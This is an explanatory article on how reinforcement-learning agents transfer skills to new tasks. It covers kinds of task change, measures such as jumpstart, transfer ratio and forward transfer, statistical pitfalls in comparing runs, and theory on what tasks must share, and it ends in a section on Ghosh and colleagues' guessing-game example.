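# How reinforcement-learning agents transfer learned skills to unseen tasks, and when transfer fails

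## What counts as a skill, and what counts as transfer?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and reward. The agent isn't shown the correct action. It acts, receives a number called a reward that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Transfer occurs when an agent uses what it learned on one task in another. Psychologists wrote about transfer in people as early as 1901. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) brought together the early work on transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks. The main motive for that work was speed, because an agent that starts from nothing often learns a hard task slowly or not at all. Taylor and Stone call the task the agent learns first the source task and the later one the target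 task.

A robot that has learned to fetch a cup in one kitchen may not be able to fetch a cup in a different kitchen, or a plate in the same kitchen. Whether it can depends on what it learned and what has changed.

### The learning loop

At each time step *t*, the robot receives a description of its situation, the state *S*ₜ, and chooses an action *A*ₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward *R*ₜ₊₁ and a new state *S*ₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto describe a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. The states are the latest joint angles and velocities, the actions are the voltages applied to the motors, and the reward is +1 for each object placed, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. The cup robot can use the same scheme if the cup's position is added to the state.

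The dynamics are the rules by which the environment responds. They are written *p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s*′ and reward *r* follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Problems of this form are called Markov decision processes, or MDPs. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and joints and the calculation of its reward. A worn motor therefore changes the task, even though it is part of the robot's body.

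The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

*G*ₜ = *R*ₜ₊₁ + γ*R*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*R*ₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The action-value function *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy from then on. It obeys a recursive equation:

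*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) Σ π(*a*′ | *s*′) *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, and the sums run over possible next states and next actions. The equation matters for transfer because it combines the rewards, the dynamics and the policy. If the robot's owner starts rewarding plates instead of cups, the stored *Q* values become wrong, even though the kitchen hasn't changed.

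### Four forms of skill

In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note that the field has mostly used the term "skill" informally. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies agents that build long behaviours out of shorter, reusable ones. Skills commonly take four forms.

The simplest kind of skill is a whole policy. Everything a robot does between leaving its dock and setting a cup on the table is one skill, and an engineer can run that policy elsewhere unchanged or use it as the starting point for more training.

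An option is a piece of behaviour defined by a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩, where *I* is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy it follows, and β gives the probability that it stops in each state. In Klissarov and colleagues' grasping example, the option might start when the object is close to the robot and stop when the gripper holds it. A higher-level policy chooses among options, making perhaps four decisions (drive to the cupboard, open it, grasp, return) while the motors go through hundreds of steps. The same grasping option could also be used for plates. However, a fixed door-opening skill can fail on a sticking door that needs a push and a jiggle, where a policy free to choose each small movement might have succeeded.

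A goal-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, *g*), takes a goal *g* as an extra input, so the same network can steer a robot to the sink, the table or the fridge, depending on *g*. The network can also take a goal that never came up in training, but its behavior is not guaranteed to be sensible.

The fourth form replaces the goal with a code vector *z*, giving π(*a* | *s*, *z*). The codes start out meaningless, and *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes how agents can give them meaning without any task reward. Before each episode (one run from start to finish), the training program draws a code at random. A second network, *q*, predicts the code from the states the robot visits, and the robot receives a reward of log *q*(*z* | *s*) − log *p*(*z*), which is high when the prediction is good. With eight equally likely codes, the reward is log 8, about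 2.1, for a certain and correct prediction, and zero for one at chance level. Training therefore pushes the robot towards eight behaviours that an observer could tell apart. One of them may involve the cupboard, but somebody still has to find out which, and there may be none that fetches a cup.

Klissarov and colleagues treat goals, codes, index numbers, programs and sentences in ordinary language as labels that select a behaviour. They add that a single network may also contain such behaviours without labels.

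Language models belong to this last case. A model that has learned to debug code through reinforcement learning has no separate debugging component. The skill lies in the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven training algorithms and ten models. In all of them, reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the weights, but the changes were scattered over nearly all of the network's weight matrices. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) gives some reason to think that skills are easier to separate than this suggests. The weight changes from reinforcement learning pointed in almost entirely different directions from those produced by supervised training on new material, so they could be extracted as a separate vector. However, such a vector contains everything that the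 training run changed, not just one skill.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order, either in a grid world or with a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels, but in the grid world a simple linear classifier could identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's internal activity. The researchers then trained one small controller per subgoal to steer that activity. When they switched the controllers on in the right sequence, the frozen network solved longer tasks with subgoals in new orders. They also built another network that learned such controllers, and when to switch between them, without labels. The original network had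 learned something like options from prediction alone, but the researchers had to train a separate tool to pick them out.

People who build language-model agents now also use "skill" to mean a package of written instructions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a main document, supporting resources such as scripts, and conditions for when to apply it. One requirement in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) is that developers can revise a skill without changing the model's weights. Skills in the reinforcement-learning sense don't meet this requirement because they are stored in the weights.

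### What can change in the kitchen

Taylor and Stone illustrate how tasks can differ with a standard toy problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They change the motor, the starting point, the goal, the reward and the controls, one at a time. The kitchen example can be varied in the same ways.

The first kind of change is to the goal, as when the owner now wants a plate, or wants the cup in the sink. Only the reward differs, so the old policy will still perform the old task flawlessly but earn no reward. What the robot has learned about moving around the kitchen still applies. Methods such as successor features can use this knowledge because they store what a policy is expected to encounter separately from how much reward each encounter brings. The robot also needs some sign that the goal is new, since nothing in the room would reveal it.

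A new layout, with the cups in another cupboard or the table by the window, is a different sort of problem. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of change in a grid world of four rooms. The agent could have reached every test situation during training if only its starting position and direction change, but not if the doorways between the rooms move. By the same reasoning, starting the cup robot beside the fridge is a milder change than making an opening in a wall.

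The dynamics change when the floor is wet, the cup is heavier or a motor is wearing out. The robot may see exactly what it saw before, choose the action that used to work, and still let the cup slip.

Changes in appearance, such as new tiles or evening light, alter the camera image but not the physics, so they would not affect a robot that received exact coordinates instead of pictures. Real changes seldom alter only one of the two. The robot benchmark in *EBench* (2026) separates new backgrounds from new objects of the same category because an unfamiliar cup has a different shape to grip as well as a different look. None of the benchmark's test textures, objects or instruction wordings appear in the training pool.

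Finally, the set of actions can differ. A replacement arm may have six joints where the old one had seven, so the old policy's output does not fit it. Actions with the same name can also have different effects. Taylor and Stone point out that if the car in their example faces the other way, "Forward" moves it in the opposite direction, and transfer needs a mapping from old actions to new ones.

Researchers differ on which of these changes create a new task. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) defines a task by its starting conditions, instruction and test of success, and assigns the physics and available actions to the "environment". Under that definition, making the floor wet doesn't create a new task. Taylor and Stone use "task" and "MDP" interchangeably, so any of the five changes creates a new task. The broader definition is better for studying transfer,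 because any of the five changes can make a skill fail.

Researchers have not studied the five equally. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing transfer. Of these, 42 varied the starting state or layout, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. One varied the dynamics alone, and none varied the reward alone. Changing the layout or appearance is easier than building an adjustable physics engine or finding a way to tell the agent about a new goal, so much of the older evidence concerns changes in layout and appearance.

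### Families of tasks

Researchers describe many kitchens at once with a contextual MDP, a family of tasks indexed by a context *c*. The context might be a level number in a game, a friction value, or a full description of a kitchen. The environment draws *c* at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. In the version Kirk and colleagues use, the reward, dynamics, starting conditions and appearance can depend on *c*. The set of actions stays the same for the whole family, so a robot with a new arm falls outside their definition.

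The agent may or may not be able to observe the context. A self-driving car receives its destination directly but may have to infer how slippery the road is.

An experimenter chooses a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, trains the agent on the first, and measures its average return on the second. In Procgen, a collection of video games with automatically generated levels, the usual procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels of a game for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels. The same generator produces the training levels and the new ones, so both come from the same distribution. A robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real kitchen faces contexts from outside the training distribution, and adding more simulated kitchens doesn't guarantee that the training set will ever include the real one.

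Unseen tasks differ in how far they lie from the training tasks. Suppose a robot trained with cups of 200 to 400 grams. A 300-gram cup it has never lifted requires interpolation, and a 900-gram cup requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues also describe a case in between, which they call combinatorial interpolation. Suppose the robot practised with cups of every weight on a dry floor, and with light cups on floors of every wetness. A fairly heavy cup on a fairly damp floor then combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way.

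Successful transfer in a contextual MDP always depends on some assumption, beyond the definition itself, about what the tasks have in common. Kirk and colleagues note that it is easy to construct a family of tasks whose training contexts contain no useful information about the test contexts.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and negative transfer

Zero-shot transfer is performance on a target task before any learning on it. Kirk and colleagues exclude any training in the test contexts and any data from them, but the agent may adjust within a single episode. For example, if a robot whose policy has a memory tightens its grip after the first second because the cup is heavy, the result still counts as zero-shot.

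Few-shot transfer is an agent's performance on the target task after a small amount of experience with it. This amount varies widely between experiments, so a few-shot result is hard to interpret unless the researchers state it.

Negative transfer is the term most open to misuse. Taylor and Stone describe it as transfer that hurts the learner's performance, which leaves open what the performance is being compared with. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, supplied the missing half. They were writing about classifiers, which try to minimise error. For an agent that tries to maximise its return *J*, their condition becomes

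*J*(*A*(source, target)) < *J*(*A*(nothing, target))

where *A* is the learning algorithm and the brackets hold the experience it learns from. The algorithm is the same on both sides, and so is the amount of target experience. Only the source training differs. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing with the best algorithm anyone could have used on the target task, because a shortfall might then be due to the choice of algorithm and have nothing to do with the earlier training.

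A low score alone therefore does not show that transfer failed. Suppose the cup robot gets 100 practice attempts in a new kitchen and then succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while an identical robot with no earlier training reaches 10 per cent after the same practice. Transfer was positive despite the low score. If the robot with earlier training reaches 80 per cent in another kitchen and the other robot reaches 90, transfer was negative, even though 80 per cent is a high score.

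The comparison also depends on the amount of practice on the target task. With none, the novice is no better than a machine making random movements, so even a badly suited skill is unlikely to do worse. Wang and colleagues point out that the novice becomes harder to beat as it practises more, and even a slight mismatch between source and target can then make the transferred skill a disadvantage. The same cup training might help a robot that gets twenty attempts in the new kitchen and hold back one that gets twenty thousand.

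## How is transfer measured, and how can one measure mislead?

A researcher can test whether the cup robot's earlier training helps in a new kitchen by training two copies of the robot there, one with the earlier training and one without, and testing both at regular intervals. Plotting the scores against the amount of practice gives two learning curves. Taylor and Stone list five ways to compare such curves. When the curves cross, the answer depends on which comparison the researcher makes.

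### Five measures of the same two curves

Suppose the two robots get these scores out of 100 at five evenly spaced evaluations, the first of them before any practice in the new kitchen:

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 240 |
| With transfer | 30 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 250 |

The robot with earlier training starts well but settles into a mediocre routine. The other robot, which has no earlier training, is ahead by the fourth evaluation.

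Jumpstart is the difference in performance before learning begins, here +30, so it can't show that the robot will later get stuck.

Asymptotic performance is the level at which a learner settles. If the fifth evaluation counts as final, the robot with transfer scored 30 points lower than the robot trained from scratch. But the from-scratch robot was still improving, so the final difference may be larger. Taylor and Stone point out that knowing when a learner has stopped improving is hard, and that finding out can take prohibitively long.

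Total reward is the area under the learning curve, which the sum of the scores approximates when evaluations are evenly spaced. After five evaluations, the agent with transfer leads narrowly, by 250 to 240. After three, it led by 130 to 70. If both agents stayed at their final levels for a sixth evaluation, it would trail by 310 to 330. Taylor and Stone consider total reward most suitable for tasks with a well-defined duration.

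The transfer ratio expresses the difference in area as a fraction of the baseline:

*r* = (area with transfer − area without transfer) / area without transfer

Here the ratio is (250 − 240)/240, or about 0.04. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant does not. If the designer gives both robots 100 extra points at every evaluation, the totals become 750 and 740 and the ratio falls to about 0.014, although neither robot's behavior changes. Subtracting points can make the ratio negative. If every score drops by 60, as it might under a penalty for time taken, the totals become −50 and −60, and the ratio is about −0.17 even though the robot with transfer is still 10 points ahead.

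Time to threshold is the amount of practice a learner needs to reach a chosen score. With a threshold of 40, the robot with earlier training does better, reaching it at the second evaluation while the other robot reaches it at the third. The robot that started fresh does better if the threshold is 80, because the one with earlier training never reaches that score. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a low threshold mostly tests how quickly an agent adapts, while one near the best possible score tests how well it ultimately masters the task. Runs that never reach the threshold have no time to record, and if researchers leave them out, the average time describes only the successful runs.

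"Transfer ratio" has more than one meaning. Taylor and Stone describe it in their list as the ratio of the two totals, which would be 1.04 in this example, but their formula gives 0.04. Zhu and colleagues define it as final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it, which gives 60/90, or 0.67. A reader could mistake that 0.67 for a large benefit, when it means that final performance was a third lower with transfer.

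Taylor and Stone conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend reporting several. They also warn that none of the five measures allows a fair comparison between domains. If one method has a transfer ratio of 0.5 in a driving game and another has a ratio of 0.2 on a robot arm, the first doesn't necessarily transfer better.

### Who pays for the source training?

All the figures so far include only the robot's training time in the new kitchen, and leave out the time already spent on source training. Taylor and Stone call this the target-task-time scenario. In their total-time scenario, source training is included too. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms "weak transfer" when source training is left out and "strong transfer" when it is included.

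Counting the source training can change whether transfer appears to save time. At the threshold of 40, the robot with earlier training needs one interval of practice in the new kitchen, and the robot without it needs two. But if the source training took two intervals, transfer takes three in total, and starting fresh is quicker. Narvekar and colleagues suggest shifting the transfer curve to the right by the length of the source training, so that the graph includes that time.

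Whether to count source training time depends on why the training took place. If an engineer built a practice kitchen solely to prepare the robot for the real one, the practice time should count. If the robot had already learned to fetch cups in a previous job, it shouldn't. Counting total time makes most sense when a person chooses a source task to help with the target. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey relied on such a choice, yet their evaluations didn't include the time spent on the source task. One source run can also serve many targets. Spread over ten kitchens, two intervals of source training add only 0.2 to each, so transfer is again faster, taking 1.2 intervals per kitchen compared with 2 without it.

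Measured transfer also depends on the unit of time. Narvekar and colleagues mention processor time, wall-clock time, episodes and actions. A million steps in a fast simulator may take less time than a few thousand on a real robot arm, so counting actions can make source training in simulation look far slower than it is.

Scores on the target task alone can also mislead. *Is Exploration All You Need?*, a 2024 paper, compared eleven exploration algorithms, which are methods for getting an agent to try unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers trained agents on one task and then changed it without warning, for example by switching which key opened a door. Many of the agents that did best on the target task had done badly on the source task or never mastered it. The paper's explanation is that a network that has not fully settled on one task is easier to retrain on another. To avoid mistaking failure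 on the source task for skill at transfer, the researchers averaged each agent's final source score with its mean target score. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent with 0.9 on the source and 0.5 on the target gets 0.7, and an agent with 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.4. However, an agent that mastered the source task and then scored zero on the target would still get 0.5, so it seems safer to report the two scores separately.

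### Scores without further training

A zero-shot test gives a single score and no learning curve. Researchers often add the generalisation gap, which is the agent's average return on the training tasks minus its average return on the test tasks. A small gap can be mistaken for good transfer when an agent does poorly on both sets of tasks. For example, if one agent scores 90 in training and 70 in testing, and another scores 40 and 38, the second agent has a gap of 2 instead of 20 but scores 32 points lower on the test tasks.

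Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero between training and test performance. The gap is also hard to interpret if the test tasks are easier or harder than the training tasks. They recommend judging agents mainly by test performance and using the gap as a supplement, to break ties or when a user would rather have a predictable agent than a high-scoring one.

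Small gaps were misleading in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Some of its agents practised on levels generated by a program. Their gaps were small because they scored badly on both the test levels and the reference set of training levels. They tended to do well on the kind of level the program generated, so they had learned to handle a different family of tasks, but the gap could not show this.

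### Gains over a base model

For a language-model agent, the usual baseline is the base model, the pretrained model before the reinforcement learning under study. Nobody would train a network from random weights by reinforcement learning alone just for this comparison. Researchers subtract the base model's score from the trained agent's score, and a positive difference on a held-out environment means that the training improved performance there, even though it didn't target that environment. This comparison doesn't count the data and compute used in pretraining. It also doesn't show whether the same amount of training in the held-out environment would have helped more, as it usually would.

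An average over environments can conceal harm. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model trained in one grid-world environment gained 21.8 points there but lost an average of 3.2 points on four others. The average over all five is a gain of 1.8 points. The average loss on the four is also misleading, because the model had a small average gain on three of them and the fourth, an online shop, pulled the average down. A table with a row for each environment shows these differences.

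The base model's score may be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most gave base-model scores well below those other researchers had obtained for the same models. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the base model does under a proper test. One paper reported a score of 49 per cent for a model on a set of mathematics problems where other groups had measured about 64. An unsuitable prompt, a poor sampling setting or a program that fails to recognise correct answers can lower the base model's score in this way. Training can then raise the score merely by teaching the model the expected format.

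A commenter on the article objected, fairly, that the other groups' testing software might have added 15 points to the trained models as well, in which case the gains would remain. Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the seven papers' trained models had not been released, so nobody could check. The papers' claims are therefore unproven rather than refuted. Comparing a trained model with its base model is of little use unless the same software tests both. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which supplied some of the higher baseline figures, found that many recent conclusions in the wider field may be too optimistic and fail to hold up under careful re-evaluation.

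### Forward transfer in a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, an agent meets tasks one after another and should ideally get better at learning new ones without losing the old ones. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, built a much-used test of this kind. A simulated robot arm learns ten manipulation tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, and then goes through the same ten again, with a million steps of practice each time. For every task, they compare the agent with a reference learner that trains on that task alone:

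forward transfer = (AUC − AUC_ref) / (1 − AUC_ref)

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the average success rate during training, so it lies between 0 and 1. The denominator is the gap between the reference learner's AUC and 1, the highest possible value. In the two-curve example, the AUCs are 0.50 and 0.48, so forward transfer is 0.02/0.52, or about 0.04. This is close to the transfer ratio only because 0.48 and 0.52 happen to be close.

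A score of 0 means the agent learned no faster than the reference, and 1 is the maximum. Negative scores can be very large. If the reference averages 0.9 and the agent only 0.45, forward transfer is −0.45/0.1, or −4.5. If the reference averages 0.1 and the agent 0.05, it is about −0.06, although the agent's success rate is half the reference's in both cases. The formula divides by zero when the reference averages exactly 1, and Wołczyk and colleagues avoided tasks that easy.

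As a result, one easy task can dominate the average. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) warns that forward transfer and plain AUC may rank methods differently. Suppose two tasks have reference AUCs of 0.9 and 0.1. A method that scores 0.8 and 0.5 on them has a mean AUC of 0.65, and one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 has a mean of 0.55. But their forward transfer scores are −0.28 and +0.06, so the method that succeeded more often appears harmful.

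Forward transfer also doesn't measure whether an agent retains a skill. In Continual World, fine-tuning, which keeps training the same network on each new task, scored 0.20 for forward transfer, and PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes it, scored 0.19. But by the end of the sequence, the fine-tuned agent had forgotten almost everything and succeeded on an average of 5 per cent of attempts across the tasks, compared with 80 per cent for PackNet.

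To judge whether 0.20 is a good score, Wołczyk and colleagues estimated the score a capable learner should reach. They trained the arm on one task, fine-tuned it on another, and repeated this for every pair. If the agent could always draw on the most helpful earlier task, its forward transfer would average 0.46. Fine-tuning and PackNet scored less than half of that. Transfer from a task to itself was also sometimes poor. At each switch, the training program emptied the agent's store of past experience and gathered new data with random actions, so the agent spent its first steps learning from bad examples. A detail like this in the procedure can lower a transfer score, and testing transfer from a task to itself is an easy way to check for it.

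*Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) still uses the Continual World formula, which gives 0.04 for the two-curve example, but other papers use "forward transfer" for different quantities. In *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for robots that learn tasks in sequence, it is the average success rate while learning a new task, with no baseline subtracted. The example would score 0.50, but the robot without any earlier training would also score 0.48. *ACCRUE* (2026) uses a similar average but compares it with that of a learner trained on single tasks, and treats gains over that learner as evidence of transfer. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) subtracts a single-task baseline from the score after training, which would give −0.30 for the example. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual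 Compositional Reasoning* (2026), a study of supervised learning, forward transfer is a ratio of the training times needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and 1 means no transfer. The example would have no value under this definition, because the robot with earlier training never reaches 90 per cent.

### How much is luck?

Two robots with the same code and training can score differently, because chance affects the network's starting weights, the actions it tries and often the task itself. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator. In the two-curve example, total reward is higher with transfer, by an average of two points per evaluation. If scores typically vary by five points between repeats, a single pair of runs can't even establish which robot is ahead.

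Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that studies in the field normally used three to ten runs. To test how this affects conclusions, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then repeatedly drew small batches of runs, treating each batch as a separate study. The median score across games, a standard summary at the time, varied so much between batches that estimating it precisely would have taken 50 to 100 runs. They also found that two algorithms, CURL and DER, had been ranked in the wrong order because they were scored differently. CURL's results used the best score reached during training, while DER's used the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, DER did far better than CURL. A comparison of learning with and without transfer would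 be misleading in the same way if one curve showed the best checkpoint and the other showed the last.

Researchers estimated how likely each algorithm reported to be better was to beat its predecessor on a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels. For several published improvements, the probability was only 50 to 70 per cent, where 50 per cent means the new algorithm is as likely to do worse as better. This measure ignores the size of the improvement, so a method that is only slightly better on every game could still score highly.

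Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number. A computer draws runs at random from each task's runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary score. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. They prefer to use the interquartile mean as the summary score, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest, because one game with a very high score can inflate an ordinary mean and a median doesn't change even if nearly half the games score zero.

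The interquartile mean can hide the harm that earlier training does to later tasks. If earlier training ruins performance on two tasks out of ten, those runs will probably fall in the bottom quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which would still show the damage.

Intervals calculated from a few runs can be too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95 per cent interval from ten runs of one algorithm on a simple navigation problem. Four of them missed the true average, as estimated from 250 runs. An interval that relied on fewer assumptions contained it, but intervals of that type are often too wide to be useful.

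### Checking a claim of transfer

Before accepting that a skill transferred, or failed to, a reader can ask:

- Is the baseline the same learner without the source training? A random policy or an older algorithm is easier to beat. If the baseline is a base model, it should have the same prompts, sampling settings and answer-checking software as the trained model.
- Did both learners get the same target-task budget, including the budget for tuning? Someone who tries twenty learning rates on the target task and plots the best has used twenty times the experience that the graph shows. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their transfer scores depend on such settings, which they chose to maximise average performance and not transfer.
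- How many seeds are there? Agarwal and colleagues got good intervals from ten runs per game, but only by pooling 26 games. A claim about a single task needs more. Matching the seeds, as *How to Find and Reuse Policies* does for its from-scratch references, removes some of the noise.
- Does the interval describe the difference between the two learners? Two separate intervals that overlap don't settle the matter. In Continual World, the 90 per cent intervals for forward transfer ran from 0.17 to 0.23 for fine-tuning and from 0.15 to 0.23 for PackNet, which is no basis for ranking them.
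- Could the agent have met the test tasks before? *Reasoning or Memorization?* found signs that Qwen2.5, a family of language models, had seen widely used mathematics problems during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with accurate rewards produced steady gains beyond the base model's limits, while training with random or incorrect rewards did not. Robot experiments can have a milder version of this problem: if an engineer saves ten versions of a policy and keeps the one that does best in the test kitchen, that kitchen is no longer held out.

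## What must two tasks share for a skill to carry over?

A skill for fetching cups in one kitchen works in a second kitchen only if the two share something the skill relies on. Theorists have defined this shared structure in several ways. The strictest definitions require the tasks to be the same problem under different names, while looser ones cover more cases but guarantee less.

### Matching states and actions

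An inter-task mapping matches each state of the target task to a state of the source task, and each source action to a target action. A robot that learned to fetch cups and now has to fetch plates could treat "plate on the upper shelf" as "cup on the upper shelf", look up what its old policy would do there, and convert that action into one for the new task.

*ASPECT* (2026), a paper on transfer guided by language, defines when two tasks match exactly. It splits each state into a part *u* that the tasks have in common, such as the robot's position, and a part *v* that differs, such as the kind of object. A mapping Φ replaces each target *v* with a source counterpart, and it must preserve the rewards and the dynamics:

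*R*_target((*u*, *v*), *a*) = *R*_source((*u*, Φ(*v*)), *a*)

*T*_target((*u*′, *v*′) | (*u*, *v*), *a*) = *T*_source((*u*′, Φ(*v*′)) | (*u*, Φ(*v*)), *a*)

Here *T* is the probability of the next state. Such a mapping is an exact homomorphism. If one existed between cups and plates, the best policy for cups would also be the best for plates once Φ had renamed the objects. Real plates don't meet this condition, because a plate is wider and flatter than a cup, so the same finger movement affects it differently.

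A useful skill also doesn't require exact equality. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, proves that a looser condition covers every exact homomorphism and some cases where none exists.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, measure how far two tasks are from an exact match. To compare a source state with a target state, they match each action available in one state with the closest action in the other. The distance between two actions is the difference in their immediate rewards plus the discounted distance between the states likely to follow. The largest distance among these matches is the distance between the two states. If the old policy was optimal in the source task and each of its actions is mapped to the closest action in the target task, its return there is at most 2*d*/(1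 − γ) below the best possible, where *d* is the largest distance between any target state and its source counterpart and γ is the discount factor.

This bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so no return exceeds 10. If the robot's owner adds 0.05 to every reward, the old policy is still optimal and the real loss is zero, because the bonus is the same whatever the robot does. The best possible return rises by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so *d* is 0.5. The bound therefore allows a loss of 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10, which equals the maximum return before the bonus.

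Tao and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of random tasks with 20 states and five actions, and the real loss never exceeded it. The much smaller figure 2*d* also held in every trial, but they have not proved that it always does. A bigger obstacle is the amount of data needed to estimate the distance, since a robot that had collected enough in the new kitchen would have little need for transfer. For 20 states and γ = 0.9, their formula requires about six million samples of every action in every state to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an estimate accurate to within 1.

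When two tasks have different states or actions, somebody also has to supply a mapping between them. Most methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed in 2009 assumed that both tasks had the same states and actions, and many of the others relied on a person to match them. None of the methods could guarantee that a source task would be useful. Taylor and Stone also cite a comparison of three measures of task similarity, in which no measure was always best.

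### Grouping situations that call for the same behaviour

State abstraction describes both tasks in the same terms and leaves out details that don't matter. A robot that works in two kitchens might reduce thousands of camera images to "cup within reach, gripper empty", whatever the colour of the tiles. Anything it learns to do under that description applies in either kitchen whenever the description fits.

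It is difficult to decide how much detail an abstract description of a state should leave out. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026; completed in 2021) uses two measures. Transfer cover is the set of target states whose abstract description also occurs in the source task. Transfer value depends on how good a policy the abstraction still permits. For example, "object within reach" covers many situations, but a robot relying on it has to grip cups and plates in the same way. "White cup, handle to the right, 20 centimetres away" permits a good grip but seldom applies.

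Vereecken and colleagues prove that if one abstraction permits a strictly better policy than another, it must separate at least one pair of states that the other merges. Merging states doesn't always make the best available policy worse, since some distinctions don't affect the best action. But the researchers argue that an abstraction can maximize both measures only in trivial cases, such as when the target task is part of the source task.

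One proposal is to group states by outcomes, which are events that matter for reward, such as stepping on a green or a red tile in a grid world. Two states are outcome equivalent if every possible sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes from both. Equivalent states can be in grids with different layouts, and a red tile can subtract 10 points in one grid and 1 point in the other.

Even this demanding test does not guarantee good transfer. Vereecken and colleagues describe two tasks with outcome-equivalent starting states. In the source task, every policy earns 1 on average, so an optimal policy may just take an immediate reward of 1. In the target task, an agent can earn 2 every time if it chooses its second action based on the result of a different first action, but the copied policy never tries that first action. Their guarantee of optimal transfer therefore covers only tasks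 in which reacting to events is no better than following a fixed plan, which is rarely true of cooking in a real kitchen.

The test also requires predictions for action sequences of unlimited length. To make it practical, Vereecken and colleagues shorten the sequences and build options on the resulting descriptions. Agents with these options learned unseen tasks considerably faster, but the guarantee of optimality no longer applied.

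### When the agent can't tell which task it is in

An agent may observe the full state of its environment and still not know how a new task works. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that this uncertainty changes which policy is best.

They illustrate it with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. A wrong answer costs one point and the agent tries again with the same picture, while a correct answer ends the episode. Suppose that training has left the agent with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three possible labels of an unseen picture. It could use any of these strategies:

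| Strategy | Correct by the third try | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 60% | No limit |
| Guess at random with probabilities 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 | 77% | 1.7 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 100% | 0.5 |

An agent that always repeats its top guess never succeeds in 40 per cent of episodes. If an agent can't remember its earlier guesses, its best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each option with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right (0.6, 0.3 or 0.1). Ghosh and colleagues derive this rule.

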